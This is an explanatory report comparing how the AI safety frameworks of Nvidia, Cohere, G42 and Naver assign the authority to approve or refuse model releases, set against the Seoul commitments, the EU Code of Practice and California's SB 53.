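# Who decides model releases under the Nvidia, Cohere, G42 and Naver safety frameworks

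## What did companies promise in Seoul about who decides a model release?

Nvidia, Cohere, G42 and Naver have each published a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and manages serious risks from its most advanced artificial intelligence models. Nvidia is an American chip designer that also releases its own models. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Naver is a South Korean internet company. A company can also state in its framework who holds release authority, the power to approve or refuse a model's release. Release means making a model available outside the team that built it, as an online service, a product or downloadable weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model).

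The promise to publish such documents dates from the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies there agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short.

### Signatories, deadline and publication

Sixteen companies agreed on the first day. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Cohere, G42 and Naver among them, but not Nvidia. Nine of the others were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The remaining four were Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China.

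Nvidia joined almost nine months later. The UK government's web page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an update note dated 7 February 2025 about "additional organisations". That day, MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to 20 signatories. The government changed its list on that date, so Nvidia may have agreed somewhat earlier.

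The signatories were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives that day as the deadline. Nvidia therefore appeared on the list three days before its framework was due.

| Company | On the signatory list since | Title of framework | Published |
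|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025, "Applicable from August 2025" |

Most of these dates come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The survey's March edition covers all four frameworks, so all four were public by then. Cohere's date is more precise because the file METR links to has "february-2025" in its name.

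The available copy of Nvidia's framework has no publication date, only the line "Applicable from August 2025" under the authors' names. August 2025 is most likely the month from which Nvidia meant to apply the framework, rather than a publication date six months late. METR was already quoting the document in March, and the passage it took from the first page, on regular review of the framework, matches the available copy word for word.

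Nvidia may also have revised the text between March and December. METR did not credit Nvidia with any accountability provisions in March, but the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) does, and quotes them. METR may instead have read the same text differently the second time. In either case, Nvidia first published the framework no later than March.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having kept their promise to publish a safety framework, including Nvidia, Cohere, G42 and Naver. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework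 for AI that runs on devices.

### What the text requires

AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents reproduces the full text of the Seoul commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight clauses, three of which directly concern release.

Under Clause II, each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. It must then assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is to doing so. The company may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed it. G42, for example, has a threshold based on what a model can do (a capability threshold). The passage that METR quotes describes a model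 that could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon.

Under Clause IV, companies must have explicit processes for a model that reaches a threshold. They may keep developing and deploying it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those left after safeguards. If no safeguard can bring them low enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

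In clause IV, "they" refers to the companies. Each signatory sets its own threshold, tests its own model, judges its own safeguards and then decides whether the result is good enough. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate. Under clause VIII, a company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models. But nobody outside the company has a veto, so the decision depends on who inside it makes the judgment.

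In the relevant clause, Clause VI, signatories promise to adhere to the earlier clauses, including by developing and reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The clause does not mention a board of directors, a chief executive, a safety committee or anyone independent of the team that built the model. A company could satisfy the wording on roles by giving the decision to its directors, to one scientist or to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

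Two of the four companies, G42 and Cohere, commented in the UK government's press release, but neither said who would decide a model release. Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, spoke of a commitment to "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, wanted companies to put most effort into the risks most likely to cause problems.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, because the signatories range from start-ups to Samsung and a single set of prescribed roles would suit few of them. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that "rigid, one-size-fits-all frameworks" would be impractical even within Nvidia, because it builds so many kinds of model for so many industries. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,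 is looser still. It says that frameworks "may" cover risk governance, and only where other company documents do not. The drawback of this flexibility is that a company can fully comply with clause VI while outsiders still don't know who could stop a release.

Clause VII offsets this a little. In it, companies commit to public transparency about how they carry out clauses I to VI, including how they assign roles. They may withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The job title of the person who approves releases probably falls under neither exception.

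The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Simkin and colleagues use a narrower definition for Nvidia, under which a frontier model "exceeds" the most advanced existing models. A model that only equaled the best would therefore be a frontier model under the Seoul commitments but not, read literally, under Nvidia's framework. They add that Nvidia has no frontier models under development. A company's definition can therefore determine whether it ever uses its release procedure for frontier models.

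### Approving, advising, overseeing and escalating

Being "responsible for safety" can mean approving releases, advising on them, overseeing the process or escalating concerns. The company can't release a model without the consent of the person or committee that approves releases. An adviser makes recommendations that someone else is free to ignore. An overseer checks that teams ran the tests, kept the records and followed the framework, but may do this only once a year and might never rule on a particular model. An employee with a duty to escalate must pass concerns up to someone with more power, but may have no power to stop anything.

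OpenAI's framework, as described in METR's March 2025 survey, separated some of these jobs. A Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, and the board of directors could overrule it. The same survey includes an example of oversight at Google DeepMind, where the AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company implements its framework. It also includes an example of escalation at Magic, where engineers who see evidence that a model has passed a performance threshold must immediately tell the leadership and the board of directors. That requirement doesn't specify what the directors do next.

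So a framework can describe plenty of committees and still leave release authority blank.

The word "board" is also ambiguous. A board of directors is legally responsible for directing a company, and it normally appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. But a company may also call a management committee a board. Such a committee is made up of executives and other staff, who ordinarily answer to the chief executive. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, for instance, consists of company officers. Managers may well know more about a model than directors do, and they can meet faster, but they are in a weaker position to refuse a launch that the chief executive wants, because he or she has a say over their jobs.

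Four questions follow for each company.

1. Who decides? The answer should be a named office or body with the power to approve or refuse a release. A general statement that teams share responsibility is not enough.
2. What triggers their involvement? A powerful committee makes little difference if models rarely reach it. The trigger might be a capability threshold, a risk rating, a concern that staff have escalated, or simply every planned release.
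3. What test do they apply? Under clause IV the test is whether residual risk stays below a threshold. A decision-maker who has only been told to find a product "safe" or "ready" has much more room.
4. Who can overrule them? This can work in both directions. Directors might stop a release that managers approved, or a chief executive might push through one that a safety committee refused. A framework that allows only the first is considerably stricter than one that allows both.

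### The European code and the Californian law

In the Seoul press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitments. Two later texts do address internal responsibility: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). METR quotes the relevant parts of both.

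Measure 8.1 of the Code is more specific than clause VI. Signatories must define who oversees the management of systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models), who "owns" those risks and manages them day to day, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. They must spread these responsibilities across the management body "in its supervisory function" (or another suitable independent body), the management body in its executive function, operational teams, and internal and external auditors where the company has them. This is close to the distinction between directors and managers, and a company that left everything to one executive would have trouble complying. But Measure 8.1 does not specify who must approve a release, and companies allocate the responsibilities to suit their own structure.

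SB 53 is less detailed about roles but has more legal force. A "large frontier developer" must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must give staff a way to report such dangers anonymously. The law also leaves the company to decide who approves a release.

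Neither text necessarily binds any of the four companies. Measure 8.1 applies to the Code's signatories, and California requires only developers that meet the statute's definition to publish a framework. METR compares both texts with the twelve companies' policies but doesn't identify which companies are covered, and it warns that a company may fall outside a regulation's scope. Nvidia says it has no frontier models under development, but it uses its own definition, so its statement doesn't settle whether it is covered. Many of the measures in safety frameworks remain voluntary, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Seoul commitments are therefore the safest common standard for these four companies, and under them each company chose its own decision-maker.

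## Which officers and committees approve releases at Nvidia and Cohere?

Under Nvidia's framework, a committee approves the riskiest models and the head of a business unit approves those one risk level below. The framework names no approver for the rest. At Cohere, the Chief Scientist makes the release decision for every product.

The people who hold these posts are harder to identify. Nvidia doesn't appear to have publicly named the members of its committee. The man who was very probably Cohere's Chief Scientist when its framework came out moved to another post within months, and Cohere doesn't seem to have announced a successor.

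### How Nvidia scores a model

Simkin and colleagues describe a preliminary risk assessment, which takes place while a product is still in design. It rates the model from 1 to 5 on three criteria: the use Nvidia intends for it, what it can do, and how independently it acts. The highest of these ratings becomes the model risk (MR) score:

MR = max(use case, capabilities, autonomy)

Simkin and colleagues list the attributes below for each level and describe the list as non-exhaustive. An "agent" is software that takes actions as well as answering questions.

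| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, translation | Only answers requests | Nobody named; engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | Nobody named; engineers document test results |
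| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Nobody named; engineers also document safeguards, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defense and security | Biometric identification, wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Business unit leader |
| MR5 | None listed | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | An independent committee |

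A model that detects objects and monitors stock in a shop scores 1 on every criterion, so it is MR1. If a hospital uses the same kind of model to detect surgical instruments, the use rating rises to 3 and the model becomes MR3. If the shop's version acts on its detections without anyone's approval, its autonomy rating is 5, and according to the table it should go to the committee.

Taking the maximum prevents a team from offsetting one dangerous feature with two harmless ones, but it also produces odd results. A defense model that identifies people biometrically and acts autonomously under human oversight scores 4 on all three criteria. Its MR score is therefore 4, so a business unit leader can approve it, while the autonomous shop system needs committee approval. If Nvidia added the ratings instead, the defense model would score 12 and the shop system 7. Since no intended use scores above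 4, a military purpose alone never makes committee approval necessary.

Simkin and colleagues concede that such a simple method has "known challenges around reliability". They still think their criteria are a better guide to risk than a compute threshold, which is a rule based on the amount of computation used to train the model.

### The committee and the business unit leader

For an MR5 model, the team should complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from "an independent committee e.g. NVIDIA's AI ethics committee". The "e.g." makes the ethics committee an example, so another committee might qualify. Simkin and colleagues don't explain what the committee must be independent of, so its members could be outsiders or Nvidia managers from other departments.

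Under the framework's literal wording, the committee approves the assessment, but the framework does not explicitly make release depend on that approval. The omission is probably loose drafting. When a reassessment raises a product's score, the framework calls for the stricter procedure before the new version is released, which would make little sense if the committee's approval did not affect release.

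Nvidia does not seem to have published the committee's members or voting rules, or said whether the chief executive can overrule it. Nothing in the framework connects the board of directors to a particular release. A board committee does oversee the company's human rights policy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Nvidia Aug 2025* (2025), and Nvidia derives the principles in its risk framework partly from human rights. Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI*, for example, includes nondiscrimination among those principles.

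At MR4 the team also completes a detailed assessment, and the business unit leader gives approval. This leader knows the product and its customers and will be accountable for it if something goes wrong, but is also likely to be the executive who most wants to sell it.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate this level with a product that moves from transportation to defense. As a transportation product, it scores 3 for its use and is rated MR3 if nothing else scores higher. Engineers document their safeguards and test results, someone reviews the documents periodically, and the product can be released without a named person's approval. When its use changes to defense, the use rating rises to 4 and the MR score rises with it, even if the model's code stays the same. The team needs a business unit leader's approval before release. Nvidia also repeats its assessments when engineers modify a component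 significantly or when a severe or frequent hazard occurs.

### How a model can leave the committee's hands

Ordinary safeguards don't lower an MR score, but restricting the model's use can. Simkin and colleagues write that a perception module for an automated vehicle stays at MR3 even if its perception is perfect.

In one example, a team starts with an MR5 model. It first defines the conditions in which the product should work, called its operational design domain. It then evaluates the model's quality under those conditions and adds technical restrictions so that the model can operate only within them. The score can then fall to MR4, in which case the business unit leader approves the release instead of the independent committee.

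The idea is sensible. Models with open-ended uses are hard to assess because nobody can foresee every situation they will be used in, so if a team really does remove most of those situations, the committee has less to worry about. The weakness is that the framework doesn't assign anyone to judge whether the restriction works. If the business unit makes that judgment, it can take over the release decision by narrowing its own product, and the committee might never see the evidence.

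This route should be much harder for a model with downloadable weights, because users can run it under conditions that Nvidia never tested. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk in such a model. Nvidia can forbid uses in its license, but the example requires a technical restriction rather than a legal one. Under the maximum rule, if the model also has a 5 for autonomy, the team must reduce its autonomy too.

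### A second score, with no approver

The detailed assessment has a separate scale, from 1 to 64, for individual hazards such as disinformation:

hazard score = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2. Higher values are worse, so a hazard that is hard to detect scores higher on detectability. Total scores range from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 for the mildest hazard to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64 for the worst.

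Engineers then estimate how far their safeguards bring the number down. In the framework's template, disinformation falls from 49 to 5 once the team blocks toxic prompts, limits how often people can use the system and adds a hidden watermark to its output. (The 49 must be a placeholder. With the published values, the formula can produce 48 or 64 but nothing in between.)

Nvidia does not assign approvers by hazard score, so a hazard's score could rise from 5 to 64 and the same person would still decide on the release, unless the MR score also changed. Nvidia does not publish a residual risk score at which the committee or the business unit leader must refuse a release. It may have internal limits, since Simkin and colleagues write that the MR score is "correlated to the maximum permissible harm". Under the Seoul commitments, a company should compare residual risk with a threshold, but Nvidia's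 approver has only a procedure to check and no public number to apply.

### Has the committee ever had a model to approve?

Under Nvidia's own narrow definition of a frontier model, it had none in development. It would classify any such model as MR5, but the MR5 criteria are much broader than that definition. They also cover an agent that acts without user approval, even if its abilities are mediocre, and a model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities that is a year behind its best competitor. On this reading, the committee could have had plenty of work even without any frontier models.

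Elsewhere, though, Simkin and colleagues write "MR5 (frontier models)", as if the two categories were the same. If Nvidia's staff apply the framework that way, the committee may never have approved a model under it.

Nvidia's criteria could give different scores to Nemotron, its family of openly available language models. A general-purpose language model scores 1 for its use because it has no intended industry, and text generation scores 2. A "wide variety of distinct capabilities" scores 4, while a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5. Whether the business unit leader or the committee approves a release could therefore depend on whether Nvidia considers the model's capabilities "distinct" or "undefined", and the framework defines neither word.

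Nvidia does not appear to have published an MR score or an approver for any recent Nemotron model. Both would naturally go in its model cards, the information sheets that accompany its models, because Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia stores all relevant risk evaluation data there. One Nvidia card has a privacy table that gives the timing of the dataset review as "Before Release" but has no field for the person who approved the release.

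Nvidia may have one more way to stop a launch. Simkin and colleagues mention separate risk management teams with the authority to "intervene in model development timelines, product launch decisions, and strategic planning", as well as mechanisms to pause development. This is potentially the strongest power in the framework, since it doesn't depend on a model's MR score, but it is also the vaguest. To "intervene" might mean to block a launch, delay it, or just raise concerns that the business unit leader can ignore. The framework doesn't name the teams or explain whose decision stands if they disagree with the approver.

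### The Chief Scientist's authority at Cohere

Cohere's chief executive delegates the "final authority to determine if our products are safe, secure, and ready" to its Chief Scientist, according to the framework Cohere published in February 2025. The framework has no scoring step that could send a product to someone else for approval.

Since the authority is delegated, the chief executive, Aidan Gomez, can presumably take it back. The framework does not specify whether he could overturn a single refusal, and it gives the board of directors no part in the decision. It covers products for "customers", so it is unclear whether it applies to research models such as Aya, a multilingual family from Cohere Labs, the company's research division.

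Cohere's Chief Scientist decides on releases based on final evaluations, which the company's modeling organization runs when a model is nearly ready. The people who build the model therefore also test it, and the Chief Scientist may well have overseen their work, since chief scientists usually lead research. The Chief Scientist will understand the tests better than almost anyone else at the company, but will be less independent than a committee from other departments would be.

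Before major releases, an independent firm tries to break into Cohere's model and the software container it ships in. Cohere's red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "may include" outsiders such as NIST, the American standards agency. These testers inform the release decision but cannot veto it.

### "No significant regressions"

Cohere defines its test for launching a model more specifically than Nvidia does. It considers a model safe and secure to launch when evaluations show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", a standard it calls its "bright line".

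A test like this is easy to repeat and fairly hard to dispute. If the new model refuses malware requests less often than the old one did, the Chief Scientist has a concrete reason to hold the launch. Customers who already rely on a Cohere model also get some assurance that an upgrade won't make things worse.

The threshold depends on the previous model, so if that model was unsafe, its successor can be just as unsafe and still pass. For example, if a model writes insecure code in 10% of test cases, a new version with the same rate shows no regression, whether or not 10% was ever acceptable.

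Small declines might also add up. Cohere doesn't publish how large a regression must be to count as significant. If the cutoff were one percentage point, five successive versions could each get worse by 0.9 points and still pass, taking the rate from 10% to 14.5%. However, the framework commits Cohere to investigating and mitigating any performance regression it finds, and the plural "versions" might mean that Cohere compares a new model with several older ones. Comparing it with the best earlier result would keep small declines from adding up, but wouldn't make the starting point safe.

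A more serious gap is that a model can become more dangerous by becoming more capable. A new model that is much better at finding software flaws could show no regression and refuse the same share of malicious requests as its predecessor, yet do far more damage with the ones it answers. Capability thresholds are meant to catch this, but Cohere has chosen not to build its release test around one.

### Cohere's case for known risks

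Cohere (2025) introduced its framework as "not focused on speculative risks" and said it would concentrate on risks that are known, measured or observable.

Cohere gives two main reasons. The first is that research on catastrophic risks is immature. Cohere argues that studies of whether language models could help someone build a biological weapon look mostly at access to information and ignore the other steps, such as turning instructions into a working weapon. It adds that these studies don't systematically compare models with other sources, such as the internet, even though a model adds little danger if a search engine offers the same help.

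These criticisms of the research were fair in early 2025. They are a weaker reason to leave such risks out of a release decision, because a developer could run the missing comparison on its own model. Cohere would then have a measured risk, which is the kind it wants to manage.

Cohere's second reason is that its models are mostly used inside businesses. It rates malware as high to very high in severity but low in likelihood in enterprise settings, because employers control how staff use their systems. It rates discriminatory summaries of job applicants' résumés as high in both. Most companies that buy a language model are far more likely to encounter biased summaries than a bioweapon plot, so these priorities are reasonable for Cohere's customers.

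The risk depends on who the customers are, and Cohere notes that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. If Cohere offered an unchanged model to a new group of users, the risk could rise without the regression test detecting it. Nvidia's procedure handles this case better because a change of use can raise the score and bring in a new approver.

Cohere's general position had not changed much by September 2026, when its chief executive, in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (Gomez, 2026), argued for safety standards based on scientific evidence and accused the largest AI companies of trying to form a cartel. He did sound more worried about hacking. "Cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better," he wrote, and he noted that a model that finds vulnerabilities in your code can find them in someone else's. He regards this risk as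 real today, and it grows with the kind of improvement that passes a regression test.

### Who is Cohere's Chief Scientist?

Cohere's Chief Scientist in February 2025 was very probably Phil Blunsom. Around September of that year, BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* called him the "former chief scientist" and reported that he was replacing Saurabh Baji as chief technology officer. The article didn't name a new Chief Scientist, and Cohere doesn't seem to have announced one since.

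Joelle Pineau, who previously led Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, had joined Cohere as Chief AI Officer a month earlier. Cohere announced that she would advance its research and product development, and BetaKit reported that she would also oversee Cohere Labs. She still held the post in 2026, according to the University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau*.

Cohere's framework gives release authority to the Chief Scientist, and neither account of Pineau's appointment mentions that authority. She may still be making release decisions, which seem to fit her job. Blunsom could have kept the authority when he changed posts, or Cohere could have a Chief Scientist whom it has not publicized. Under the published wording, the decision still belongs to the Chief Scientist, but it is unclear who holds that post.

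The summary of Cohere's *Building trust in AI* (2025), a post on its governance published on 10 December 2025, does not confirm or change who approves a release. It refers in general terms to "frameworks, practices, and policies" that guide how the company develops and uses AI. The post did not replace the older Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, which Cohere's *Legal Terms & Policies* still listed in August 2026 alongside the company's "AI Governance Approach".

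Cohere's advice to its customers is stricter. Its guide *AI governance for enterprises* (2025, updated May 2026) tells companies to make clear who evaluates each use of AI, who has the authority to approve it and what requirements it must meet first.

Meanwhile, Cohere has kept releasing models. Its *Release Notes* have entries for six dates between March and August 2026, one of them a retirement notice, and they include Parse, a model that turns complex documents into clean, structured text. In June, Cohere was advertising North Mini Code as its "first model for developers". Cohere doesn't appear to have said who approved any of these releases. The regression test is also harder to apply to new kinds of product, because it isn't obvious which earlier version Cohere should compare a first model for developers with.

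Cohere's leadership is still changing. In September 2026 Cohere (2026) announced a merger agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. Two senior appointments will follow when the deal closes, including Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, as Cohere's chief operating officer. In November Cohere appointed Jaya Baloo as its first chief information security officer. Under the February 2025 framework, the Chief Scientist still decides whether a model is "secure", though Baloo would be an obvious person to ask.

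## Which boards and committees approve releases at G42 and Naver?

At G42, two committees approve AI systems before launch, but a separate team is responsible for signing off on projects. At Naver, the board makes the final decision on AI safety matters. Neither of Naver's frameworks lists which releases must go to the board, so service teams can probably launch most products without board approval.

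Both companies have reorganized since they first published their frameworks, G42 within eight months and Naver after about two years.

### The four officers on G42's first board

G42's *Publications* page dates its framework, which METR and the nonprofit SaferAI helped to develop, to 5 February 2025. The framework set up a Frontier AI Governance Board, and G42 announced its four members:

- Andrew Jackson, Chief Responsible AI Officer
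- Adele O'Herlihy, Head of Responsible AI
- Martin Edelman, General Counsel
- Alexander Trafton, Head of Technology Risk

Jackson led the board, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). Although called a board, it was a management committee, but judging by their titles, none of its four members ran a product or sales department, so they were further from the commercial side of a launch than Nvidia's business unit leaders are.

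The board's published duties don't include approving releases, but G42 described the list as incomplete, so the board may have approved them too. In the passage that METR quotes, the board "shall oversee all frontier model operations", which includes reviewing safety protocols, risk assessments and escalation decisions. It also proposes updates to the framework, routinely checks whether G42's most capable models comply with it, investigates reports of non-compliance and prepares a plan for responding to breaches. It escalates material breaches to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, so it probably couldn't settle the most serious cases alone.

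G42 was more definite about what should happen when safeguards fall short. It matches its capability thresholds to four Deployment Mitigation Levels, which set how well a model's safeguards must resist misuse. At level 2, even a determined person should not be able to reliably get advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At level 4, the safeguards should withstand a concerted, state-backed attack. If G42 can't achieve the level a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. A parallel scale covers security, including protection against theft of the model's weights. If G42 can't achieve the necessary security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

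G42's test is better than Cohere's because the standard doesn't depend on how safe the previous model was. But "restricted" is weaker than the Seoul commitment "not to develop or deploy", since G42 could restrict a model by selling it only to selected customers. The rule also doesn't specify who decides that the safeguards have failed.

### Two committees approve, and a team signs off

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on 7 October 2025, describes a different structure. G42 calls its internal work on AI ethics and safety "responsible AI" (RAI).

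The Frontier AI Governance Board is missing from the report. A Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee appears to have replaced it, since G42 describes the committee's work in nearly the same words it used for the board in February. G42's online summary of the framework still refers to the board.

| Body | Role in a release | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| RAI Executive Council | None stated for individual releases | Sets strategy, gives final approval to policies, reports to the board of directors |
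| Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee | Evaluates and approves frontier, sensitive and high-risk uses before deployment | Plans the response to incidents |
| RAI Review Committee | Evaluates and approves AI products and systems before deployment | Can halt projects "in extreme cases"; investigates incidents after launch |
| RAI Team | Signs off on projects | Assesses risks, advises product teams, monitors safeguards |

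A project goes through two reviews. Before development starts, the Review Committee looks at an assessment of the project's likely risks, and frontier models and sensitive uses go up to the frontier committee. If either committee finds the risk too high, the developers work with the RAI Team to reduce it. If they can't, "the project does not proceed". After the developers have built and tested the system, the relevant committee must confirm that they have identified and adequately mitigated the risks before they can launch it.

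G42's two committees seem to have release authority, but other passages suggest that they only advise the RAI Team. G42 makes the RAI Team responsible for "signing off on projects and greenlighting these as AI initiatives", and it writes that both committees "inform the Team of their assessments". G42's workflow diagram places "Sign-off required before go-live" directly after the two committees' review but doesn't identify who signs.

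A launch most plausibly needs approval from both a committee and the RAI Team. A committee's refusal must be binding for the sentence about projects not proceeding to be true, and the RAI Team can then withhold its own sign-off from a system that a committee has approved. "Greenlighting" may instead mean admitting a project to G42's AI program at the start, in which case the committees alone decide on launch. If the committees only advise, which G42 has not explicitly ruled out, the RAI Team could release a system over their objections.

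The RAI Team is not an ideal final approver because its staff advise the product teams and help them solve the problems that the committees find, so they may end up approving their own fixes. G42 describes the Review Committee as an independent body with no conflicts of interest with any team in the group. That would make it the better final approver, but G42 hasn't listed the committee's members, so outsiders can't check the claim.

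G42 gives the Review Committee the power to halt a project but doesn't list that power for the frontier committee, which handles the riskier systems. This hardly matters before launch, because the frontier committee can refuse approval. If a frontier model turned out to be dangerous after launch, the frontier committee would run the incident response but might need the Review Committee to stop the project.

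G42's Review Committee determines whether a system is justified and fits the company's "overall risk thresholds". In the workflow diagram, business leaders set the acceptance criteria for AI systems. If the committees apply those criteria, the people who want to launch a product help set the standard for approving it.

The Executive Council gets its authority from G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. It might be able to overrule a committee, since it has "strategic decision-making authority" over the whole process, but G42 doesn't mention such a power over individual releases. The council may not have started work by October 2025, when G42 wrote that it had settled the council's terms of reference and that the council was "ready to actively engage". In February the company had allowed six months for the initial setup of its governance structures.

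### Exceptions to G42's policy

A G42 business leader who expects to depart from the RAI Policy must get explicit approval in advance under the separate Enterprise Risk Management Framework. If an exception is temporary, G42 makes someone responsible for bringing the project into compliance by the time the exception ends.

The policy consists of a set of principles and 23 initiatives for putting them into practice, including red teaming, the Frontier AI Safety Framework and both committees. An exception could therefore, in principle, excuse a product from red teaming or a committee's review. The transparency report doesn't identify who grants exceptions, and that person or body may have as much influence over a release as either committee.

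Large companies commonly have a procedure like this, and it is better for a business leader to ask for an exception beforehand than for the RAI Team to discover a breach later. Temporary exceptions are reasonable for an online service, because G42 can withdraw it if the team misses the deadline. They are much less suitable for downloadable weights, because G42 can't recall copies people have already made.

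### Who holds G42's posts now?

G42 does not name the members of either committee in its October report, and at least two of the four people on the February board have since changed titles.

Jackson was Group Chief AI Officer by September 2025, according to AI Magazine's *Dr. Andrew Jackson* (2025). G42 (2026) used the same title for him at the India AI Impact Summit the following year. AI Magazine also credits him with leading the development of Jais, an Arabic language model. His new title drops the word "responsible", which suggests that he oversees more of G42's AI work. If he also leads the frontier committee, he could be reviewing models he has a professional interest in releasing, much like Cohere's Chief Scientist.

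G42's leadership page now lists Edelman as a member of G42's board and general counsel of G42 USA, and Bashar AlRosan as Group Chief Legal and Compliance Officer. The framework reserved a committee seat for the "General Counsel", and either man could plausibly fill the equivalent seat today. If Edelman does, one committee member also sits on G42's board.

Trafton's and O'Herlihy's current posts are unclear. Neither is on the leadership page, though a page for top executives might never have included them.

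### Naver's route to the directors in 2024

Naver (2024) announced its first safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. The available copy of Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) has that date on its cover, but it lists its manager as the AI Safety Center, which Naver didn't set up until March 2026, so Naver must have reissued it. The passage on governance matches word for word the one METR quoted in December 2025, so the reissue doesn't seem to have changed who decides.

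An issue could pass through three bodies:

1. The Future AI Center brought different teams together to discuss the potential risks of AI systems.
2. A risk management working group determined which of these issues to raise to the board.
3. The board, or its risk management committee, made the final decision.

Naver's later framework makes clear that the board that makes decisions is the board of directors. Naver is the only one of the four companies whose safety framework explicitly gives directors a decision-making role. However, the working group had great influence over which issues reached the directors, who might never hear of an issue it judged not worth raising. The framework contains no criteria for this choice and doesn't identify the group's members. It also refers to "issues" rather than releases, so the directors might have ruled on a general question, such as whether to offer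 a certain kind of product, without considering a particular model.

The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reported in January 2024 that Naver's Future AI Center had about 100 staff and answered directly to Choi. Its first head, Ha Jung-woo, was already running an AI innovation center at Naver Cloud. The new center's job was both to advance AI technology and to make it safer. Ha could presumably take a concern straight to Choi, but he was also responsible for the progress that the concern might slow down.

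### The three layers of the 2026 framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (ASF 2.0) is dated 7 July 2026. Naver unveiled it at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety, according to Lee (2026) in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*. The main change is from assessing models to assessing the services that use them. Naver argues that one model can pose different risks in different services, and that many services now combine several models, some from other companies.

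Service teams form the first layer. They plan and run AI services, develop models and apply ASF 2.0 with guidance from the AI Safety Center.

The AI Safety Center belongs to the second layer, under the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. (Naver shortens this title to CRO, which at many other companies means chief risk officer.) Unlike the Future AI Center, it works only on safety, so its head doesn't have to balance safety against research progress. The disadvantage is that it sits inside another executive's department, whereas Ha's center reported directly to Choi. Naver writes that the AI Safety Center "maintains its independence", but the powers it lists (managing, supporting and training) don't include stopping a launch.

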